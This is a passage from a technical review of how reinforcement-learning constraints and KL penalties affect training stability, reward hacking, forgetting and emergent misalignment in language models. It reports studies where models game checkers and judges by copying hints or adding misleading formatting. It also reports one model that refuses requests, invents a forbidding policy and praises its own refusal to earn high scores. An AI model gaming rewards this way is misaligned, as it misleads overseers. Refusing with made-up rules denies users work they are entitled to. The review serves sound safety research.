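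On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, FlashREINFORCE succeeded in 98.3% of games in familiar settings and 96.5% in unfamiliar ones. The best published result among its competitors was 90.5% and 86.3%. After 40 training steps, removing both the gate and the token weights lowered success in familiar settings from 81.0% to 35.0%. This suggests that some correction for old data helps, but because both were removed together, the test doesn't show how much the response-level limit contributes.

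### What developers use

Developers of large models have not settled on one unit for constraining updates. In their EPIC paper, Li and colleagues list Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet as recent models that use GSPO's response-level clip, and DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as models that use GRPO's token-level clip. MiniMax has continued with CISPO instead, and Ai2's tmax 9b uses DPPO's mask.

A method labeled token-level or sequence-level may use both kinds of constraint. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, used GRPO's token clip together with a mask that removes whole failed responses.

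These choices show that either unit can work in a large run if the rest of the system suits it. They are only weak evidence that one is better, because developers also choose how fresh the data are, whether to replay routes and how to weight responses. Familiarity may also have influenced the choices, since Alibaba's Qwen researchers developed GSPO and DeepSeek's developed GRPO.

### An experiment that varies only the unit

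The closest existing test is FlashREINFORCE's comparison of response and token masks at the same threshold, but the same threshold does not produce the same change in the policy under both masks. Suppose 10 tokens in a response of 1,000 each have a divergence of 0.05 and the others have none. The average divergence is 0.0005, so a response mask with a threshold of 0.001 keeps every token's gradient, while a token mask with that threshold removes the gradients of the 10 tokens that changed.

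A better experiment would compare limits on tokens, prefixes and whole responses, with each threshold adjusted so that the policy moves by the same average KL divergence per update. Researchers would need to measure this divergence on separate responses from the rollout policy, because each mask selects a different part of the training batch. The limits would use the same measure and the same rule for updates that move a probability back towards its old value, and the runs would share the same data, importance weights, advantages and number of updates.

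One more run should use no mask and a learning rate low enough to produce the same average divergence. If it performed as well as the masked runs, the masks would be helping mainly by limiting how fast the policy changes. Runs with the same average divergence can have different maxima, so a second set of runs should match the maximum instead. This would test the argument behind Trust Region Masking, whose error bounds depend on the maximum divergence.

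The experiment would have to be long, because in one test the benefit of FlashREINFORCE's gate became clear only after about 4,000 updates. Several runs per method, scored at a checkpoint fixed in advance, would show whether the differences exceed normal variation between runs. Repeating the runs at two response lengths, with and without routing replay, would test the main theoretical prediction. If accumulated change is the reason to limit prefixes or responses, the advantage of those limits over a token limit should grow with response length and persist after replay has reduced the mismatch.

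## Whether a constraint limits reward exploitation

A constraint only has to keep training stable if the reward is accurate. When the reward is wrong, even a stable run can make the model worse, because the optimiser reinforces whatever scores well. A program that checks code may accept an answer that fails on untested inputs, and a language model acting as a judge may give full marks to an answer that just praises itself. Developers have traditionally used a KL penalty toward the reference model to limit this exploitation. How well the penalty works depends on how far the model has to move from the reference to exploit the reward, and that distance can be very small.

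### How little change exploitation requires

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the reference model's responses exploit the reward, and that training raises the fraction to *q*. Grouping responses into exploits and all others can only reduce a KL divergence, so the divergence over the response must satisfy

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\geq\;q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

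If exploits rise from 0.1% to 50% of responses, the right side is 0.5 log 500 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.999), or about 2.76 nats. The model can reach this minimum exactly if it keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The following table gives the minimum for other outcomes, starting from 0.1%:

| Exploits after training | Minimum KL per response | Average per token over 2,000 tokens |
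|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 nats | 0.000007 |
| 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 2.76 nats | 0.0014 |
| 99% | 6.78 nats | 0.0034 |

A budget that is small per token can therefore permit a complete change in one behaviour. If the first token determines whether the model exploits the reward, all 2.76 nats can occur there while the other 1,999 next-token distributions stay the same.

Common penalties allow much more than the rise to 50% requires. At a penalty coefficient β of 0.05, the limit is 20 nats per response, about seven times as much.

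### The size and the direction of a change

A KL penalty influences which high-scoring responses the model learns, because equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference model at the optimum. Suppose that correct answers and exploits both earn 1, all other responses earn 0, and β is small. If the reference model answers a question correctly 25% of the time and exploits the reward 0.1% of the time, exploits make up only 0.4% of responses at the optimum. If it answers a harder question correctly only 0.01% of the time and exploits the reward at the same rate, exploits make up 91%.

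The penalty protects less when exploits score higher than honest answers. A reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds of an exploit by *e*<sup>Δ/β</sup>. If all honest answers earn the same reward, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses makes up more than half of them once β falls below about 0.14Δ.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what such a penalty can guarantee when an automated checker accepts some wrong answers, which they call hacks. A divergence of *K* from the reference model limits how far the probability of a hack, *p<sub>H</sub>*, can move:

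$$|p_H-p_{H,\text{ref}}|\leq\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}$$

This limit is informative only for small divergences. At 0.02 nats, it caps the change in the probability of a hack at 10 percentage points. The two-group formula is stricter for rare exploits. At the same divergence, an exploit that starts at 0.1% can reach only about 1.2%. But a penalty guarantees a divergence of at most 0.02 nats only if β is at least 50 times the possible gain in reward, which is far above the usual values unless the checker already accepts almost everything.

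Both formulas limit the size of the change without determining its direction. An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows why that matters. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, with a checker that read only the last pair of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. They then trained the model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, for 20 rounds of 16 responses:

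| | Correct | Hacks | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.6% |
| After GRPO with audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Applying the same grouping argument to these three categories gives a minimum divergence of 0.80 nats for the run that learned to copy the hint and 1.04 nats for the run that learned the task. A limit of 0.9 nats would therefore allow the model to learn to copy the hint but prevent it from fully learning the task.

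Correct answers and hacks earned the same reward in this experiment, so it may seem surprising that hacks took over. Moya and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simple model that has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response. If *p<sub>G</sub>* is the probability of the correct response and *p* is the total probability of acceptance, gradient ascent changes the odds at the rate

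$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$$

The more common of the two accepted responses increases its lead. This pattern doesn't always hold in a language model, where the growth of hacks also depends on how the responses share weights.

A KL penalty counteracts this drift between equally rewarded responses. If every prompt had the average starting proportions, the optimum under a weak penalty would keep the original ratio, with about 44% correct answers and 56% hacks. That is much better than 2.2% correct but still well below the result with audits.

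The audits labeled accepted answers as correct or incorrect, information that the penalty lacks. The training software used these labels to steer each update away from hacks. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers, an average of 72 per run, still produced 95.2% correctness.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the checker's feedback cannot replace this information in general. However the accepted answers are divided into correct ones and hacks, swapping the two labels doesn't change the checker's rewards, so any method that uses only those rewards makes the same updates. An update that makes hacks rarer under one labelling makes correct answers rarer under the other. No such method, including a KL penalty, can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers.

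The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, so a penalty may still work on a particular task. Developers often know something the theorem leaves out, such as that the reference model rarely exploits the reward. The penalty is useful to the extent that this is true.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A checker's reward has a maximum, but a learned reward model may occasionally give a bad response an enormous score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addresses this problem. According to its subtitle, a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, which become rare only slowly as their size increases.

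Suppose the reference model's responses score above *t* with probability 1/*t*², purely because of errors in the reward. Training then moves 1% of the probability onto responses that score above *t*. For comparison, the last column assumes a thinner tail, with probability *e*<sup>−t</sup>:

| Threshold *t* | Contribution of these responses to the average reward | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a thin tail |
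|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 10 | 0.08 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | at least 10,000 | 0.22 nats | about 10,000 nats |

With the thin tail, each extra unit of reward adds about one nat of divergence, so a large enough β makes the penalty outweigh the reward from exploitation. With the heavy tail, the reward grows a thousandfold while the divergence less than triples. For any fixed β, there is then some policy for which exploitation adds more reward than penalty, even though 99% of its responses are unaffected.

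Capping the reward removes the infinite gain, but rare exploits can still earn the maximum score. The two-group calculation then applies.

### Experiments with a KL penalty

To measure exploitation, researchers need a second reward that the policy is not trained to maximise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) established a common design. A strong "gold-standard" model stands in for the true reward and labels the data used to train a weaker reward model. The researchers then train a policy on the weaker model's scores and evaluate it with the gold-standard model. In their experiments, the weaker model's score kept rising after the gold-standard score had begun to fall. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score.

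In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with newer models. Their gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers to open-ended requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its ratings, then trained three models on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

Most models trained with judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. Using the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The model exploited the judge in a similar way at every weight.

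These weights may have been too small. If all exploits in a group get one score and all other responses get a lower one, the gap between them is at least 2 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. At the optimum, a penalty would need a weight above 0.29 to stop an exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses from reaching half of them. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty is also weak against rare exploits. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a typical penalty, but it does not show that a much stronger or better-estimated one would fail.

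Better judges led to a different kind of exploitation. With judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the models' gold-standard scores kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these models, they found that it consistently refused the request, invented a policy that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. The same model scored 89.6% for creative writing on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, so a high score from a second, stronger judge does not prove that an answer is good. These runs had no KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would have helped.

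#### Where a penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues avoided that problem by using grade-school mathematics, where they could check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with one of two rewards: a rule that checked the answer and its format, or a score from a small language model that had seen the correct answer. The table gives the true accuracy after training, including results for gradient regularisation, their alternative to the KL penalty:

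| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the 1.5B model trained on the judge's scores lost almost all its ability to answer correctly. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add needless brackets and invented formatting tags that misled the judge. The penalty prevented most of the loss. The 1.5B results come from single runs, but an improvement of more than 50 points is unlikely to be chance. With the more reliable rule-based reward, the same kind of penalty lowered accuracy, by 7.9 points on the 0.5B model, whose results are averages over three runs.

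The results of the two studies can both hold. In the mathematics task, correct answers could also earn high scores, so a model near the reference could do well without exploiting the reward. In the open-ended task, honest answers may rarely have earned a 9, so exploits would have earned meaningfully more reward. The optimum formula predicts that a KL penalty will help more in the mathematics task. The studies also differed in their models, judges and training lengths, so this explanation needs a direct test.

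### Gradient regularisation

Instead of limiting the distance from the reference model, gradient regularisation discourages solutions where a small change in the weights would greatly change the reward. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient to the training loss. Computing the gradient of that penalty exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it in three steps:

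1. They compute the ordinary gradient of the loss, *g*<sub>1</sub>, at the current weights θ.
2. They move the weights to θ + ε*g*<sub>1</sub>, with ε = 0.001, and compute a second gradient, *g*<sub>2</sub>, on the same responses.
3. They restore the original weights and update them with

$$g=g_1+\gamma\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{\varepsilon}$$

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, computing the second gradient raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

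The theory assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, so if the measured reward jumps when only the formatting changes, the jump is probably an error. Ackermann and colleagues prove that flat solutions limit how often the policy produces pairs of similar responses with very different rewards, and that such pairs make the reward model less accurate. The proof uses continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so it does not cover text directly. In mathematics, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the assumption of gradual change may not hold.

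The experiments give the method more support. In the runs trained on a judge's scores, the gradient norm rose as exploitation began. On open-ended requests from the AlpacaFarm dataset, a 3B model trained on a learned reward beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final answers, so this test can detect exploitation of the reward model but not of GPT-4.1-Nano.

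The path of training matters as well as the theoretical optimum. Periodically resetting the reference model has the same optimum as a weaker KL penalty, but on a summarisation task it raised Pythia 1B's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched it. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm fell and the reward model became more accurate towards the end of each stretch between resets.

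Gradient regularisation also has no information about whether answers are correct. If a checker accepts every response, the gradient is zero and the method does nothing, however many answers are wrong. In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues found that hacks became more common under gradient regularisation, while audits made them rarer. Gradient regularisation can remove exploits that depend on sharp errors in the reward, but those that depend on a broad error, such as a consistent preference for flattery, could survive.

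### Whether the unit of a step limit matters

A policy can exploit its reward even when it is trained on fresh data. Ackermann et al. and Moya et al. made at most one update with each fresh batch, so clipping based on probability ratios would have removed almost nothing. A better trust region makes the optimiser follow the measured reward more reliably, which is harmful when that reward is wrong.

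DPPO, which limits the change in the next-token distribution, illustrates the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on open-ended requests with a learned reward model. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, an external benchmark that compares answers using a language model as the judge:

| | Learned reward, step 150 | Learned reward, step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate, step 150 | Win rate adjusted for length, step 150 |
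|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | – | 69.38% | 59.39% |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 45.24 | 72.20% | 77.05% |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 70.27 | 79.93% | 80.90% |

At step 150, DPPO had a higher learned reward and better external scores than GRPO, so some of its faster progress carried over to the benchmark. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Their results do not show which method exploits the reward more for a given amount of progress. GRPO's reward at step 450 was still below DPPO's at step 150, so comparing the two at the same step cannot separate the effect of the constraint type from that of learning speed.

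The unit of a limit can affect how quickly an exploit spreads. Consider 2,000-token responses in which an exploit starts at 0.1%. In one case, a single rare token at the start triggers it. In the other, it depends on small changes spread evenly over all the tokens. The table gives the fewest batches needed for the exploit to reach 50% if each batch moves the policy exactly to the limit:

| Limit | One rare token | Spread over all tokens |
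|---|---|---|
| Token ratio of at most 1.2 (PPO) | 35 | 1 |
| Token ratio of at most 1.28 (DAPO) | 26 | 1 |
| Geometric mean ratio of at most 1.0004 (GSPO) | 8 | 8 |
| Change in token probability of at most 0.15 (DPPO) | 4 | 1 |

In the first case, the ratio clip slows exploitation the most because it constrains rare tokens the most. DAPO and DPPO constrain rare tokens less, so they also constrain rare exploits less. In the second case, GSPO slows exploitation the most because it measures the accumulated change.

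Averaging can also hide the first kind of exploit. Trust Region Masking measures the divergence with the rollout policy as the first argument. A rise in probability from 0.1% to 50% at one token then adds only 0.69 nats, which averages to 0.00034 per token over the response. The response would pass the method's limit of 0.001 on the average divergence but fail its limit of 0.05 on the largest.

Real updates are usually much smaller than these limits, though a large step can exceed them even with clipping. A limit that resets with every batch slows the rise of an exploit but does not prevent it. The slower rise gives developers more time to notice the exploit and stop the run. The limit would also slow the spread of an equally rare honest strategy.

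The main comparisons of token, prefix and response limits do not show whether any of them reduces reward exploitation, because they used mathematics problems with known answers and did not measure exploitation separately. A suitable experiment would train the same model under each type of limit on a reward with a known flaw, such as a weak judge of mathematics answers, and record true accuracy. It would need several updates per batch and, like the experiment proposed for accuracy, thresholds that give every method the same average KL divergence per update.

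Researchers could then compare true accuracy at equal levels of measured reward and at equal distances from the initial model. If the curves coincided, the unit of constraint would affect only the speed of exploitation. If one method kept a higher true accuracy at the same measured reward, its constraint would be changing what the model learns. The test should include one exploit that a single rare token triggers and another that depends on many small changes, because the arithmetic implies a different ranking of the methods for each. Repeating the runs with and without a reference penalty would show whether step limits add any protection beyond that penalty.

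## Whether a constraint prevents drift in behaviour that was not trained

Even when a reward is accurate, training can change behaviour that the reward does not measure. A model that learns to search the web may get worse at mathematics, mix languages in its answers or write shorter responses. To prevent this drift, a constraint has to limit change over the whole run and on the prompts where the drift occurs, but most constraints do neither.

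### What a limit leaves unmeasured

Small changes from many updates can add up. At any prefix, the total variation distance between the first and last policies is at most the sum of the distances that the individual updates cover:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_0,\pi_n)\leq\sum_{k=1}^{n}D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_{k-1},\pi_k)$$

If each of 1,000 updates moves 0.001 of the probability from one token to another, always in the same direction, the total shift is 1, and a policy that always chose the first token ends up never choosing it. A limit on each step could easily allow this, because near a probability of 0.5 a shift of 0.001 has a KL divergence of only about 0.000002. If the updates went in random directions, the total shift would typically be about 0.03. Side effects of training probably fall between these extremes, since a reward tends to push the shared weights in fairly consistent directions.

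A penalty on distance from a fixed reference model covers the whole run, but developers calculate it on the training prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain what this leaves out. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the average KL divergence per token on a set of prompts is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

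The Fisher matrix *F* describes how sensitive the model's predictions on a given set of prompts are to each weight, so the same update can be small on one set and large on another.

Suppose a model has two weights. Its predictions on the training prompts have a sensitivity of 1 to the first weight and 0.01 to the second, and the values are reversed on all other prompts. Moving the weights by 0.1 and 0.5 produces a divergence of about 0.006 on the training prompts and 0.125 on the others, 20 times as much. This can happen in practice because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of each weight, so a weight with little influence on the training prompts may still move a long way.

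Luo and colleagues also prove a bound for the prompts that matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and responses have at most *T* tokens, the expected reward on an earlier task can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}$$

where *D̄*<sub>old</sub> is the average KL divergence per token on that task's prompts. For responses of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.00002 limits the loss to 10 percentage points, while an average of 0.001 allows a loss of 71. To use the bound, developers need prompts from every task they want to protect, and for a general-purpose model they cannot list them all.

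### Lost skills

Reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

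Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They took a small network trained to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. The KL divergence from the original model on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

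In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The distance from the original model therefore seems to matter more than the training method. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. They also prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradients converge to the successful policy nearest to the starting model. The proof assumes that any mixture of two possible policies is also possible, which is not generally true of neural networks.

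Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions raised accuracy on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO with a penalty coefficient β of 0.05 raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the penalty left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same in every setting except Llama models trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues made each update immediately after generating the responses, so clipping had no effect. The runs without a penalty therefore had no active limit on policy change, but they still mostly avoided forgetting.

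They attribute this to training on the model's own recent answers. Supervised training also caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data. Training on somewhat outdated data may therefore cause little forgetting too, but neither study tested reinforcement learning with the long delays of asynchronous systems.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 and an average loss of 0.9 points on other tasks. Supervised training on the model's own answers to general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 but a loss of 14.0 points. Divergences may not be comparable across tasks because response lengths differ, so one KL budget cannot guarantee the same protection against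 forgetting on every training task.

#### Evidence that reinforcement learning can forget

In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused forgetting when the new task required behaviour far from the model's starting point. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that KL-regularised reinforcement learning disturbs old behaviour only by an exponentially small amount when old and new behaviour overlap very little. This result assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, which an ordinary task reward does not ensure.

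Luo and colleagues tested a harder case by training vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on each task immediately after training on it ("learned") and at the end of the sequence ("final"):

| Method | 2B learned | 2B final | 4B learned | 4B final | 8B learned | 8B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
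| Supervised | 57.5 | 35.3 | 62.8 | 40.3 | 62.6 | 42.6 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 66.1 | 56.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 58.7 | 52.2 | – | – |
| GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 70.1 | 55.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised training, but models trained without a KL penalty still lost 9 to 15 points. With the penalty, the loss fell from 11.6 to 6.5 points on the 2B model and from 10.9 to 6.5 on the 4B model. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting is therefore stronger than their results support. The 2B model did learn much less with the penalty, and its final accuracy was lower, but the 4B model's final accuracy rose by 3.7 points. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026)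 also reports only a modest effect from GRPO's standard penalty.

GSPO's limit on the whole response did not prevent forgetting. Models trained with GSPO forgot more than those trained with GRPO at every size, although they had also learned more, and final accuracy was higher with GSPO on two of the three models.

CPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, limits the weights directly. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most, on the assumption that they matter most to that task, and it penalises the absolute change in those weights during later tasks. The choice of weights matters, since protecting a random set of the same size gave a final accuracy of only 56.2% on the 4B model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight movement predicts forgetting poorly, but they measured movement across the whole model, so the two findings are compatible. CPO also kept divergence on earlier tasks'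 prompts much lower than GSPO did, and the difference grew in later stages.

#### Training an agent in several stages

Developers usually combine reinforcement learning with supervised training, which makes the cause of forgetting harder to identify. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four stages, using GSPO for all the reinforcement learning:

| After training on | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | Online retail service | Following instructions |
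|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online retail service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Following instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The retail stage, which erased most of the gains in mathematics and search, began with supervised training and then used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues took text written by the mathematics-stage model and checked whether later versions still ranked the same next token first. At positions where the original model was uncertain, agreement on mathematics problems fell from 73.8% before the retail stage to 67.2% after the supervised step, and was still 67.2% after reinforcement learning. The supervised step therefore caused nearly all of this change. It is less certain that it also caused the loss of skills, because they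 did not report accuracy between the two steps.

The final stage used only reinforcement learning. It restored part of the search and mathematics ability and cost 4.4 points in retail service.

Loss from reinforcement learning alone is clearer in a separate model. When the base model was trained with GSPO on instruction following, its accuracy on AIME fell from 6.5% to 0%, while its accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 65.1% to 80.2%. The fall could reflect lost mathematical ability or a change in how the model formats and ends its answers. Either way, GSPO's narrow limit on each update did not prevent it.

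### Misbehaviour beyond the training task

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's values and behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several ways to prevent emergent misalignment while fine-tuning on harmful examples from four fields (code, law, medicine and security). One method added a KL penalty to the supervised loss to keep the model close to the original, well-behaved model on the training examples. The penalty prevented the broad misbehaviour and kept answers coherent, but it also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, some of which a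 provider might want to allow if it is relatively harmless. The penalty also hindered learning on a harmless synthetic arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's.

This helps to explain how a penalty on the training prompts can affect behaviour elsewhere. Two models that give the same answers to the training prompts receive the same penalty, even if one misbehaves everywhere else. The penalty therefore probably prevents the broad misbehaviour by suppressing the narrow behaviour that leads to it. It also suppresses useful changes.

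The protection may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which the misbehaviour spread after very little training without the penalty.

The most successful defence in their tests was to add ordinary conversations to the training data, which directly trains the model's behaviour outside the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues chose conversations that the original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. With *L* as the average negative log-probability per token, the score for each conversation was

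$$\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{original}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that reduces the influence of conversations with an unusually low loss. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent on general questions, so the researchers filtered them out. Conversations chosen at random protected the models less well and also reduced coherence.

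This evidence for a KL penalty comes from supervised training, in which the model is given the harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate a harmful answer before a reward can reinforce it, so the same penalty may have a different effect. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting, and models trained with GRPO forgot little on average. But those models were trained on harmless tasks with accurate rewards, where developers would be less likely to expect misconduct to spread.

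### Coherence

A response can earn full reward and still be hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning despite token-level clipping and a weak KL penalty. Diverging from the reference by 20 nats would have lowered the reward by only 0.02, less than a 3-point rise in accuracy would have added. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

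Token clipping does not reliably prevent incoherence either, and it can reduce the variety of a model's answers. Under GRPO, which uses token clipping, entropy fell almost to zero in the EPIC comparison, which leads to repetitive answers. In the DPPO runs it rose too high, which can lead to garbled ones.

GSPO's clip measures how much a response's probability has changed, but it does not measure whether the text is well formed. Wang and colleagues argue that the clip makes training more coherent because all the tokens in a response share one decision. In their search experiment, however, when they applied GSPO without supervised training first, the model made frequent formatting errors and more and more of its responses reached the length limit. They did not run GRPO under the same conditions, so a token-level limit might have done no better. A response-level limit can still protect coherence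 indirectly when unstable training would otherwise damage it, as in the mixture-of-experts runs where GRPO collapsed and GSPO did not.

Even training a model to match a competent one at every token can fail. To restore the search skills lost in the retail stage, Wang and colleagues trained the later model to match the search-stage model on its own responses, using the same kind of KL divergence as a reference penalty but no task reward. Soon every response reached the length limit and none had a valid format. The search-stage model gave very low probabilities to some connecting words and to the tokens that end a response, so the loss discouraged the later model from finishing. A token-level loss ignores how each choice affects the text that follows, which may have made this worse.

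Adding the opposite KL divergence at positions where the search-stage model was uncertain made training stable. This term discourages the trained model from dropping any of the search-stage model's likely choices. This suggests that the direction of a divergence can matter as much for coherence as its size.

### Changes in length that the constraint causes

A constraint can itself change how long responses are. A rule that rejects a response for a single breach, as Trust Region Masking does, removes a larger share of long responses than of short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, the rule rejects about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 80% of 16,000-token ones. In a batch that starts with equal numbers of both, 82% of the remaining responses are the 1,000-token ones.

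How this affects length depends on whether the rule rejects successes, failures or both. Suppose 40% of the short responses and 60% of the long ones succeed, with an advantage of 0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. The table shows the average contribution per original response, counting rejected responses as zero:

| Responses subject to rejection | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
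| None | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| All | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| Failures only | −0.07 | +0.26 |
| Successes only | −0.12 | −0.14 |

Without rejection, training correctly favours the long responses. Rejecting both successes and failures weakens that preference, and rejecting only failures exaggerates it. Rejecting only successes reverses it, even though long responses still succeed more often.

If token changes are random, a limit on the average change has the opposite bias and restricts longer responses less often, because more of the changes cancel out. For example, if token log-ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the geometric mean ratio would exceed GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004 in about 26% of 1,000-token responses but only 0.6% of 16,000-token ones.

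#### Why GSPO can shorten responses

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, published in February 2026, traces a different length bias to the way GSPO weights tokens. Like GRPO, GSPO divides each response's gradient by its length. This favours short successes, but it also penalises short failures more per token, which favours longer answers.

In GRPO, the two effects roughly balance. GSPO clips far more tokens, and developers often set its upper limit further from 1 than its lower limit, so it removes more failures than successes. According to the paper, successes then dominate the gradient and responses become shorter. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the experiments used a range of 0.998 to 1.0025, which is only slightly wider on the upper side, and the paper does not report how many successes and failures the clip removed.

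The correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the division, so the gradient, apart from clipping, becomes

$$g_{\text{LUSPO}}=A\,\bar r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

In the experiments, LUSPO produced longer responses and higher accuracy than GSPO:

| Model | GSPO length | LUSPO length | GSPO on AIME 2024 | LUSPO on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
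| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

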